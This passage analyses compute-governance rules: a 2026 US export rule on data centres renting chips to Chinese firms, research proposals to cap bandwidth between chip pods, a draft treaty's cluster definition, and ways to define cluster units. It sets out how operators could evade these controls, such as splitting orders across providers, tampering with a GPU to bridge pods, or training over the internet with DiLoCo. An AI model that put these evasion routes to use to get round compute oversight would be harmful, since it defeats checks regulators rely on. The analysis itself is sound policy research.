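Large cloud companies routinely run their sites in roughly this way, copying customers' files between sites and moving work to wherever there is spare capacity. On a plain reading, a provider's data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia could count as one linked unit even if the connections between them are far too slow for ordinary training. Three Vera Rubin racks for Chinese customers, one in each country, would total 30 million TPP.

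Operators could also design around the three functions. If a site must perform all three to count as linked, a provider could stop replicating data between two sites and count them separately. A training run across both sites would probably still link them, since each site keeps a copy of the same weights and does part of the same job. But the provider might not know what its customer is running, and a customer can link the sites itself over the public internet with a method such as DiLoCo.

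An even simpler way to stay under the threshold is to split the order among unrelated providers. A Chinese company could rent one Vera Rubin rack from each of 20 providers and have 200 million TPP, nearly 17 times the threshold, without any single provider exceeding it. The racks would be hard to combine for ordinary training, because gradients would have to travel between companies' networks, but they would work as well as 20 racks in one hall for answering users' questions. It is unsettled whether BIS would treat such providers as linked.

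It is also unclear whether the total applies to each customer or to all Chinese customers together, because the introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If it applies to each customer, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 2 million TPP each. If it applies to all of them together, the seventh would put the data centre over the limit.

### Who objects, and to what

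The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster comes closest to criticising the way the rule adds sites together, advising companies that this and the threshold are key issues to raise with BIS. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also calls some of the rule's legal claims about existing data centres contestable. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

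Other critics object to the rule's effects. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that it would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's existing and new data centres, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

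Who drafted the definitions has also caused some unease. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS has spent decades deciding which processors belong to the same computer, and the rule's definition of "linked", which contains no number, looks like the work of people without that experience.

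### The same thirty racks under each definition

Thirty GB200 NVL72 racks in one hall, with ordinary 400 Gbit/s links to each GPU, have a combined TPP of 86.4 million. That equals about 5,460 H100s, or 2.7 times the computing power DeepSeek used for V3. To compare the rules, we can ignore for now that they apply in different countries.

| Definition | Bandwidth test | Distance test | Result for the 30 racks |
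|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer (2022) | None | Yes, a fixed volume | 194 of 200 petaflops at 32 bits: just under |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 100 Gbit/s | Yes, one data centre | 5% of the threshold at 16 bits, 22% at 4 bits |
| Proposed reporting rule (2024) | Over 300 Gbit/s | None | The same |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | None | None | 11% of a country's allocation |
| Interim final rule (2026) | No speed, but separate sites must be networked | None | Over seven times the threshold, if Chinese companies rent them all |

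Much of the difference between the thresholds comes from what each rule is for. The 2023 order was meant to find the few largest clusters in the United States, so 30 racks were too few to matter. The 2026 rule is meant to deny rented computing power to companies that could not legally import the chips, and 30 racks would give such a company a lot of it.

The 2026 rule's purpose also explains why it could do without a network speed test. BIS wants to limit the computing power available for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model needs hardly any bandwidth between groups of chips. A test like the one in the 2023 order would have let a provider serve Chinese customers from any number of poorly connected racks. Without such a test, however, the rule treats 49 CS-3s on separate jobs the same as 49 joined by SwarmX, even though the separate ones could never train one large model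 together at a useful speed.

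## Proposals to cap the links between groups of chips

Researchers have also proposed rules that would stop separate machines from working as one large cluster. Chips would exchange data at full speed inside a preset group, called a pod, and only slowly with anything outside it. An owner could run many pods side by side but would struggle to train one large model across them.

### The fixed set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced this idea in 2024 as the "fixed set". Their report covers technical ways to exempt products that 3A090 and 4A090 would otherwise cover. A chip that works only in a small pod is less worrying to export, so a fixed set could have justified looser controls. Sastry and colleagues described much the same mechanism that year.

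O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, compare two designs. The first is a fixed set, in which each chip connects only to the other members of its pod. A tamper-resistant component checks for altered firmware or extra chips, and the pod stops working if the component finds either. The second is an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets how many partners a chip may have and can change the number later.

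Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed set of permitted chips makes them hard to replace because a replacement looks like an unauthorized chip. An adjustable cap avoids this problem, but an attacker can try to forge the instruction that raises it.

It is also unclear which component should enforce either design. Management software tracks the layout of the whole cluster, but the owner might tamper with it. Network switches are harder to alter but can detect only the devices plugged into them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip, so that whoever issues the keys decides which chips can decrypt each other's traffic. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its PCIe link but would probably need more for its NVLink ports.

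They also warn that a few compromised devices could bridge pods. In data-parallel training, a pod can add its gradients internally and send a single total. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin NVL72 can send 200 GB/s to the scale-out network, so one tampered GPU out of 72 could send the gradients of a trillion-weight model out of the rack in ten seconds.

O'Gara and colleagues define the pod by its number of accelerators, but leave that number and the pod's external bandwidth as open research questions. Counting accelerators works only while they are roughly alike. By TPP, 128 Rubin GPUs equal about 1,130 H100s, and 128 of Cerebras's WSE-3 wafers equal about 2,000 H100s.

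A wafer is already close to a fixed set, since nobody can add silicon to it and its external links are slow for its size. But those links still run at 150 GB/s in each direction, far above any cap researchers have suggested.

### One megabit per second

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put numbers on the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They chose a pod of 128 H100s because Meta used groups of that size for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. They then worked out a cap in four steps:

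- **Ordinary training.** Each pod sends about 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, and receives as much.
- **Inference.** A pod takes in at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.
- **Economical training.** Pods might exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would cut the traffic to 13.1 MB/s.
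- **The cap.** To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, they suggest 125 KB/s in each direction, which is one megabit per second.

This is about 10,000 times lower than the 1.3 GB/s cap that would slow ordinary training of DeepSeek-R1 a hundredfold. Almost all of the difference comes from the allowance for economical training.

Scher and Thiergart would enforce the cap with special networking equipment. A physical switch would select the slow link or a normal fast one, and inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch without seeing any code, weights or data. They rate this as highly feasible within two years. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training.

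The equipment would work on chips already in use, but a government that left the agreement could restore the fast links just as easily. The calculation uses H100s throughout and gives no equivalent for a rack or a wafer.

### The draft treaty's covered cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that advocates halting the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It uses a bandwidth figure to help decide which chips belong to the same "covered chip cluster", but does not limit the speed of any link. Governments would have to move every covered cluster into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days.

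A set of chips is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are physically co-located
- the total bandwidth between their separate hosts or chassis exceeds 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or about 3.1 GB/s
- their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

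The figures are consistent with each other. The draft lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824, so 16 of them have a TPP of 253,184. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 16 have 1,280 GB. An earlier text, *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounded the H100's rate up to 990 trillion and had no memory limit.

MIRI set its limit at 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting hobbyists, since 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a private owner would need roughly 50 to 160 of those computers to reach the limit. MIRI also set the limit higher because small clusters are hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but would have difficulty finding fewer than 100.

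The draft names the GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as covered clusters. None of its examples is a wafer, so the Cerebras and Tesla rows below are interpretations of its definition.

| Machine on its own | TPP | Share of the 253,184 limit | Covered by its computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 126,592 | 50% | No |
| Dojo tile | 144,800 | 57% | No |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 250,000 | 99% | Barely not |
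| Two Rubin GPUs | 280,000 | 111% | Yes |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 1,500,000 | 592% | Yes |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,880,000 | 1,138% | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10,080,000 | 3,981% | Yes |

The result for the CS-3 depends on its clock speed, which Cerebras has not published. At the previous generation's clock speed, its TPP would be 253,440, 0.1% over the limit. Memory could settle the question, depending on which memory counts. The wafer has only 44 GB, but its external MemoryX unit typically holds at least a terabyte. The draft uses the term "accelerator memory", which might include MemoryX. MIRI's explanation of the limit refers to high-bandwidth memory, which would exclude it.

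Co-location alone is enough, so it doesn't matter whether NVLink is a network or internal wiring. Three eight-GPU servers in one building are covered even if no cable joins them. The counted unit is in effect the building, and the draft does not say whether ownership of the chips matters. On a plain reading, a commercial data centre where 17 companies each keep one H100 is a covered cluster.

The bandwidth condition matters mainly for chips at different sites. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, but the definition adds up the bandwidth between all the hosts, so many slower connections can together reach that threshold. For example, 48 gaming computers with RTX 4090 cards have just over 16 H100-equivalents. If each exchanges data with the others over a 1 Gbit/s home connection, the total is 24 or 48 Gbit/s, depending on whether each transfer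 is counted once or at both ends.

| Proposal | Group | Size | Bandwidth to the outside | Racks and wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Pre-authorised number of chips | Set by the authorisation | Drastically limited | Counts chips |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Fixed pod, or chips under an adjustable cap | Open question | Open question | Counts accelerators |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Pod behind special network equipment | 128 H100s | 1 megabit per second | Counts H100s |
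| Scher and colleagues | Chips in one place or on one network | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | No cap; 25 Gbit/s joins sites into one cluster | Names two rack-scale systems |

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a pause, include fixed sets of chips among the mechanisms in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. But they consider interconnect speed too complex and variable to be the main trigger and would use it for secondary checks.

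### A trillion weights through a capped link

A model with one trillion weights has 2 TB of gradients at two bytes each, so at every exchange each pod sends 2 TB and receives 2 TB. Without a cap, this takes a server of eight H100s about five seconds, since each GPU can send 50 GB/s to the scale-out network, according to SemiAnalysis. A Vera Rubin rack, which can send 14,400 GB/s, needs about a seventh of a second.

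| Cap in each direction | Where the figure comes from | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 GB/s | The 25 Gbit/s in the draft treaty, used as a cap | 11 minutes |
| 2 GB/s | Stretches a 10-second step a hundredfold | 17 minutes |
| 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

These times depend on the model and the cap, not on the pod, but the number of pods needed depends heavily on what a pod is. The next table assumes a 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 took. It also assumes that the chips work in 16-bit formats at 40% of their peak speed, an illustrative figure that Scher and Thiergart use for training. The last column shows how long one pod alone would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

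| Pod | Peak 16-bit rate (petaflops) | Pods needed for 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | One pod alone, 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 7.9 | 407 | 10 years |
| 128 H100s | 127 | 26 | 228 days |
| GB200 NVL72 | 180 | 18 | 161 days |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 | 12 | 100 days |

A faster pod finishes its share of each step sooner and then waits just as long for the exchange, so under a fixed cap it spends a larger fraction of its time waiting. But it can also do more without any exchange. In a little over three months, a single Vera Rubin rack could complete a training run that the draft treaty prohibits, without sending any gradients outside the rack. No cap on external bandwidth can prevent that. A pod limit therefore has to restrict the computing power inside the pod as well, and a limit of "one rack" would allow more computing power with every new generation of racks.

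By contrast, small pods have an advantage because each one gets its own allowance. Under a cap of 2 GB/s per pod, the 407 servers could together send 814 GB/s, but the 12 Vera Rubin racks could send only 24 GB/s.

Training software could make use of this. A server of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so it cannot hold the model anyway. Training usually stores four numbers per weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages that help to set the size of each update. At two bytes per number, that comes to 8 TB, or 13 servers. (A GB200 rack has about 13 TB and a Vera Rubin rack about 21 TB, so either could hold a full copy.)

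Suppose that 13 servers each hold a thirteenth of the layers and pass activations along the chain:

1. Training a trillion-weight model takes about 6 trillion operations per token, so the 13 servers together process about 6,900 tokens per second.
2. With activations as wide as those of Llama 3.1 405B (16,384 numbers, or 33 KB per token), each server in the middle of the chain sends about 0.45 GB/s to its neighbours. That is well under the cap.
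3. Each server needs to exchange gradients only for its own thirteenth of the weights, or 154 GB. At the remaining 1.55 GB/s, this takes about 100 seconds.

The cap meant to stretch a 10-second step to 1,000 seconds thus stretches it to about 100. The estimate assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 use only a small part of their weights for each token, so they would process more tokens per second and send more activations.

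The same method fails at 125 KB/s, because the chain could pass fewer than four tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for a much narrower model and got 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with generous allowances for compression. Meta processed about 2.6 million tokens per second when training Llama.

### What the cap does to inference

A regulator can't just choose the lowest cap, because people also need to use the models. The 125 KB/s cap is only about 1.5 times what Scher and Thiergart's pod needs for inference, and newer hardware needs more than the cap allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that a group of 72 processors needs about 1.4 MB/s, or 11 times the cap.

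Raising the cap to 1.5 MB/s would make room for those tokens, but it would slow the economical kind of training only ninefold instead of a hundredfold. The gap between the two uses narrows as hardware improves, because token traffic grows with the speed of the pod while the size of a gradient exchange depends only on the model.

Scher and Thiergart expect tokens to compress to less than one bit each. Even at one bit, the 72 processors would need only 90 KB/s, which would fit under the original cap.

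Copying a trillion weights into a pod at 125 KB/s would take 185 days, so Scher and Thiergart would open the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. But a developer could also use these openings to send gradients, letting each pod train alone for two days and then combining the results, about 45 times in a 90-day run. At ten seconds per step, the pods would train for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the several hundred in the experiments they cite. Inspectors would probably need to check what passes through the open link.

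Pictures, sound and video are also much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that many pods could handle only text, while others could operate under closer supervision.

A deeper problem is that inference no longer always fits inside one pod. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that about ten chips could hold some of the best models, though a pod of perhaps 128 would run them more efficiently. NVIDIA's Groq racks and Rubin GPUs divide the work on each request, so they have to exchange intermediate results, which are much larger than tokens. Cerebras spreads a large model over 20 or more wafers. A cap around each rack or wafer would block both arrangements. A pod large enough to contain them would have more computing power for training, and the table above shows how much one rack can already do.

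### Training that rarely communicates

Pod limits work because training normally requires constant communication between pods. Methods such as DiLoCo remove this requirement by having each pod train its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The pods then average the changes to their weights and continue from the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods often cut synchronisation by a factor of up to 500, which could make training possible at ordinary internet speeds.

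The published tests are on small models, though. Scher and Thiergart list several:

- With 150 million weights, DiLoCo roughly matched standard training while exchanging results only every 500 steps.
- With 1.1 billion weights, a later version did slightly worse than standard training at 125 steps between exchanges and worse again at 500.
- A separate technique compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

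By mid-2025, startups had trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The trillion-weight model in the example is 100 times larger.

If the methods did scale, the loose cap of 2 GB/s would barely slow training. With 500 steps between exchanges, a 10-second step and no compression, each pod would need to send 2 TB every 5,000 seconds, or 0.4 GB/s. That is a fifth of the cap, so the pods could send the data while they kept computing. The cap of one megabit per second would still work, because even with 100 steps between exchanges and 100-fold compression, sending the remaining 20 GB would take nearly two days, compared with 17 minutes for the 100 steps.

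Scher and Thiergart therefore think improvements are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens completely, though they acknowledge that multiplying the two savings together is rough. They also note that the method would fail, even without any progress in compression, if developers spent most of their computing power generating training data with an existing model, because that work is inference, which the cap would allow.

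A similar objection applies to the draft treaty, which leaves small clusters unmonitored. A developer could collect thousands of them, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and use them together to train a model over the internet. The treaty forbids this, but an inspector who found one small cluster could not easily prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs. The simulator's results led MIRI to add the 1,280 GB memory limit. Sixteen H200s have the computing power of 16 H100s but about 2,260 GB of memory, so the limit allows only nine of them in one cluster. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, for a total of tens of thousands, each with technicians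 who might report the operation.

These estimates are as uncertain as the ones they were made to answer, because the simulator predicts model quality at scales nobody has tried. MIRI's case is stronger on secrecy, because tens of thousands of sites would be hard to hide even if the training method worked well.

Others conclude that regulators should not depend on cluster limits alone. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and checks on what a cluster is running the most. It would have less effect on controls that make chips report their location or require a renewable licence to operate, because these apply to each chip wherever the other chips it is working with are.

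Another approach is to record the traffic between chips instead of slowing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals for network taps and for "digital perimeters" that commit an operator to a record of the cluster's traffic. Such a record need not slow training, and inspectors could compare it with the work the operator had declared, although they would still have to decide where the perimeter runs.

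*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the strongest sceptical position to Mueller: AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require control over all networked computers. The same paper warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The 10-billion-weight models are too small to show whether that will happen.

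## Five candidate units tested against the same machines

Inspectors need to know where one unit ends before they can slow or record the traffic between chips. Rules and proposals have defined the unit as the die, the package, the server, the scale-up domain or the site. The table below applies all five definitions to a Cerebras CS-3, Tesla's Dojo, a GB200 NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. TPP measures the computing power inside each unit. The bandwidth figures add both directions and exclude traffic to memory in the same package.

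| Unit | Measure | Cerebras CS-3 | Dojo | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | TPP | 2,980 | 5,792 | 20,000 | 6,250 |
| | External TB/s | 2.9 | 16 | 11 | over 0.4 |
| Package | TPP | 250,000 | 144,800 | 40,000 | 12,500 |
| | External TB/s | 0.3 | 36 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Server or chassis | TPP | 250,000 | 868,800 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
| | External TB/s | 0.3 | up to 90 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
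| Scale-up domain | TPP | 250,000 | 17.4 million | 2.9 million | 4.8 million |
| | External TB/s | 0.3 | 40 | 7.2 | 38 |
| Site with 10 megawatts | TPP | 100 million | 96 million | 239 million | 82 million |
| | External TB/s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Several cells rest on assumptions:

- **Dojo.** The chassis is a tray of six tiles, and 90 TB/s requires all ten outer tile edges to face other tiles. The scale-up domain is the 120-tile system that Tesla designed. Its 13 TB of interface-card memory implies about 400 cards, each with 0.1 TB/s of Ethernet.
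- **CloudMatrix.** Dividing the system's 270 TB/s among 384 chips gives 0.7 TB/s each. The scale-out network is assumed to run at 400 Gbit/s per chip, as in the first GB200 racks. The die figure leaves out the link between the two dies in a package.
- **Site.** The whole 10 megawatts goes to the machines, with nothing for cooling, and one 400 Gbit/s line leaves the building.

The ranking of the machines reverses as the unit counted gets larger. Cerebras's package has 20 times the TPP of Huawei's, but Huawei's scale-up domain has 19 times the TPP of Cerebras's. At the site level, all four are within a factor of three of each other.

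Going from one NVL72 tray to the full rack multiplies TPP by 18, but external bandwidth falls slightly, from 7.6 to 7.2 TB/s. A limit on external bandwidth alone would therefore treat a tray and a rack almost identically.

### What an inspector can identify

Dies are the hardest to count, because they sit under the lid of a package and an inspector would need X-rays or the maker's documents. Packages have part numbers, and export officials already classify them. Servers are easy to count too, but some important hardware contains no processors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 12 racks that hold 32 chips each and four that hold only switches. An inspector who added up TPP by rack would score the four switch racks at zero, but without them only the slower scale-out network would connect the 48 servers.

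The edge of a scale-up domain is easy to see in an NVL72, where the copper cables stop at the rack. In a CloudMatrix, the fast links run between racks. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than inside them, and the extra delay is under a microsecond, so measuring speeds wouldn't reveal where one server ends. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) accordingly calls all 48 servers a single scale-up domain.

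An inspector could look for the edge in software instead, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that data centres mix network designs and suppliers, so one tool may not work everywhere.

Sites are the easiest unit to find, at least when they are large. Scher and colleagues would look for chips by tracking supply chains and power consumption and by relying on whistleblowers. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because distributed training lets many data centres act as one, hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and few companies make the chips.

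### What repackaging changes

A maker can change the number of dies without changing what the customer gets. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two identical dies that share eight stacks of memory, so counting dies would give 768 units in a CloudMatrix, each with half the chip's TPP.

The package is only a slightly more robust unit. If Huawei bonded two 910Cs to one base, the TPP per package would double to 25,000, but the 384 chips would work together much as before. Splitting a package does more harm because its dies lose their fast links.

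Servers are the weakest unit on this test. If NVIDIA replaced each four-GPU tray with two trays of two GPUs, each server's TPP would fall from 160,000 to 80,000, but every GPU would still reach the other 71 at full speed.

None of these changes would affect the scale-up domain, because it depends on the links. To shrink it, a maker would have to slow or remove some of those links, which makes the machine worse at large jobs. An operator might switch links off in software before an inspection and restore them afterwards, so the rule would need wording like "programmable to have", which the October 2022 export control used.

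The number of sites can depend on where the walls are. Two halls on opposite sides of a street are two sites, even if fibre connects them, unless the rule says otherwise.

### What the next generation does to each unit

The scale-up domain stands up well to repackaging, but it has grown the fastest. NVIDIA's went from eight GPUs to 72, and Huawei's went from 384 chips to a design for 8,192. The Huawei design raises the TPP of one domain from 4.8 million to 66 million, so a treaty that allowed "one scale-up domain per pod" would have allowed nearly 14 times as much computing power without an amendment.

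Dies and packages grow too. A processor die has a TPP of 15,832 in an H100 and about 70,000 in a Rubin GPU, and TSMC plans packages with seven times today's silicon area. But the number of GPUs per server has fallen, from eight in an H100 server to four in an NVL72 tray. A per-server limit would have become looser or tighter over time for reasons unrelated to the computing power of the whole system.

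Of the five units, the site is the most durable concept. But when BIS applied its November 2026 rule to data centres providing "significant" compute, it also had to cover linked data centres.

### Defining a unit by its connections

The scale-up domain is the candidate unit least affected by repackaging, because its boundary depends on how the processors are wired together. A rule could make this explicit by counting processors as one unit if links above a set rate connect them.

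Hu and colleagues describe a cluster as a graph in which each node is an accelerator and each edge is a data path. They allow a node to be several tightly linked accelerators, which leaves the choice of unit open. Executive Order 14110 and the rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) both used such a definition, referring to machines "transitively connected" by fast networking. BIS invited comments on its thresholds, and Chaudhry (2024) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* recommended a registry of large groups of chips and kept the order's definition, which applies only within a single data centre. Without that limit, a chain of links can go on indefinitely.

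The drawing shows eight servers. The double lines are links of 100 GB/s in each direction, and the single line is one ordinary network port of 50 GB/s, or 400 Gbit/s.

```
A1 ==== A2          B1 ==== B2
||      ||          ||      ||
A3 ==== A4 -------- B3 ==== B4
```

Under the 300 Gbit/s threshold that BIS proposed, every link in the drawing counts. Following the links from A1 leads to all eight servers, so they are one unit. If the owner adds more squares in a row, each joined to the last by a single port, the unit grows until it includes the whole building, although the first four servers exchange data no faster than before.

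The alternative is to measure how well the two halves of a group can communicate. Split the processors into two equal halves in every possible way, add up the rates of the links that each split would cut, and take the smallest total. Network engineers call the result the bisection bandwidth:

B = the minimum, over every half S, of Σ w(i, j), for i in S and j outside S

Here w(i, j) is the rate of the link between processors i and j. (Where switches sit between processors, each switch goes on whichever side makes the total smaller.)

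One square has a bisection bandwidth of 200 GB/s, because any split into two pairs cuts at least two double lines. The eight servers together have only 50 GB/s, because a split between A and B cuts a single port. A row with an even number of squares also has 50 GB/s, whatever its length. A rule requiring at least 100 GB/s would therefore count each square as a unit but not the building.

A fixed figure in GB/s would still fail for real networks. Hu and colleagues describe the fat-tree layout of NVIDIA clusters, which lets every node reach any other at full speed and can connect up to 100,000 GPUs. With 100 GB/s per GPU, the two halves of such a cluster could exchange 5,000 TB/s, far more than the halves of any rack. Dividing the bandwidth by computing power solves this problem, as the table shows.

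| Group | TPP (millions) | Bisection bandwidth (TB/s) | TB/s per million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Cerebras WSE-3 | 0.25 | 7 | 28 |
| Dojo cabinet of 12 tiles | 1.7 | 27 | 16 |
| One GB200 NVL72 | 2.9 | 65 | 23 |
| One CloudMatrix 384 | 4.8 | 135 | 28 |
| Two CS-3s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Two GB200 NVL72s | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Two CloudMatrix 384s | 9.6 | 38 | 4 |
| 100,000 H100s in a fat tree | 1,583 | 5,000 | 3.2 |

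The wafer figure is a rough calculation. A square grid of 900,000 cores has about 950 rows, so a cut down the middle crosses about 950 links, each carrying about 7.4 GB/s. In the NVL72, each of the 36 GPUs in one half can send 900 GB/s to the other half and receive as much. The same calculation applies to CloudMatrix because its network is non-blocking, so its switches can carry everything the chips send.

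The wafer, the Dojo cabinet, the NVL72 and the CloudMatrix are built very differently, but they all fall between 16 and 28 TB/s per million TPP. Every larger group in the table is at 4 or below. A threshold of 10 would count each machine as one unit and would not join it to its neighbour over the ordinary network. The Dojo cabinet is the least clear case, because its grid can continue into the next cabinet.

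The gap may not last. A Vera Rubin NVL72 is down to 13 TB/s per million TPP, because NVIDIA doubled NVLink's speed while TPP rose three and a half times. One more generation like that would put the rack below 10, and the rule would split it into smaller units even though its links were faster.

An owner could also try to dilute the figure by connecting an NVL72 to 72 idle GPUs over a slow network, which would give the combined group a tiny bisection bandwidth. The definition would therefore have to apply to any subset of the processors, and the unit would be the largest subset that passes. Finding that subset in an arbitrary network is computationally hard, but data centres mostly use regular layouts, where an engineer can find it by hand.

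The more serious objection is that bisection bandwidth matters much more for some ways of dividing work than for others. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* explains that ordinary networks between servers suit data and pipeline parallelism, while splitting individual layers across chips needs frequent, small, fast exchanges. Splitting layers therefore needs a wide cut. Data parallelism can manage with a narrow one, because each side can add up its own gradients and send a single total. DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB of gradients would take 27 seconds to cross the 50 GB/s port in the drawing. A row of 100 squares could combine its gradients in about a minute, since each port carries one running total in one direction and the result in the other.

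Following links step by step would therefore catch a building whose machines could train one model together, which the bisection test would miss. The bisection test is better at finding the edge of a pod. The executive order, the BIS proposal and the draft treaty do not measure bandwidth across a cut.

O'Gara and colleagues write that finding the limits of one cluster is already a challenge, and that it may be harder still to tell how many clusters, possibly in different countries, are working on the same training run.

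### Three ways to state the limit

Once a rule has a unit, it can limit the speed of each link, the total bandwidth leaving the unit, or that total divided by the unit's computing power. US controls have used the first two. The entry for equipment that joins computers has a limit of 2 GB/s per link, and the 2022 chip rule capped total bandwidth at 600 GB/s. BIS also capped total memory bandwidth in January 2026. The closest US measure to the third kind of limit is performance density.

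The next table counts a rack or a wafer as the unit and adds both directions throughout.

| System | Each external link (GB/s) | Total external bandwidth (GB/s) | GB/s per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 100 | 7,200 | 2.5 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 200 | 28,800 | 2.9 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 25 | 300 | 1.2 |

**A rate per link** is the easiest unit to check and to get around. Each of the 18 NVLink connections on a GB200 GPU carries 100 GB/s, the same as its one InfiniBand port. On the H100, a single NVLink connection is half as fast as the InfiniBand port. NVLink is faster overall because each GPU has 18 connections, so a limit on each link can't separate a scale-up network from a scale-out one. An owner could also replace one fast link with several slow ones or, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, send data through the PCIe connection to the server's main processor and from there to other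 chips.

**Total external bandwidth** closes those routes if the inspector counts every network. A GB300 NVL72 has 14,400 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth for its GPUs, plus a separate network for storage and management. NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* states that the card for this second network has two 400 Gbit/s ports but can carry only about 480 Gbit/s in total. Over 18 trays, that adds about 2,200 GB/s, or 3,600 GB/s if the inspector uses the ports' labelled speeds.

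Adding incoming and outgoing traffic together also loses information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests separate limits for each direction, because a pod of 128 H100s takes in up to 85 KB/s when reading prompts but sends out only about 17 KB/s when writing text. Under a single combined limit, a developer could use whatever allowance incoming text leaves unused to send out gradients.

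**Bandwidth per unit of computing power** changes least from one generation to the next. From GB200 to Vera Rubin, the rack's total external bandwidth quadrupled, but the ratio rose only from 2.5 to 2.9. Cerebras's WSE-3 Turbo doubled both bandwidth and computing power, so its ratio is still 1.2. The Vera Rubin figure is based on the GPU's 4-bit speed, and at 16 bits it would be 6.3.

A short calculation shows how the second and third kinds of limit differ in their effect on training. Take a model with W weights, stored at two bytes each, and a unit that processes b tokens per step. The arithmetic takes about 6 × W × b operations. If the unit performs F operations per second and can send B bytes per second, then:

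- time spent on arithmetic = 6Wb / F
- time spent sending gradients = 2W / B
- sending time as a share of arithmetic time = F / (3bB)

The ratio of time spent sending gradients to time spent computing does not depend on the model's size. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 128 H100s processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 131,000 tokens. With that batch, and chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a GB200 NVL72 would spend 5% as long sending gradients as computing. A CS-3 would spend 11% as long, or about 21% if it has to receive the weights twice per step.

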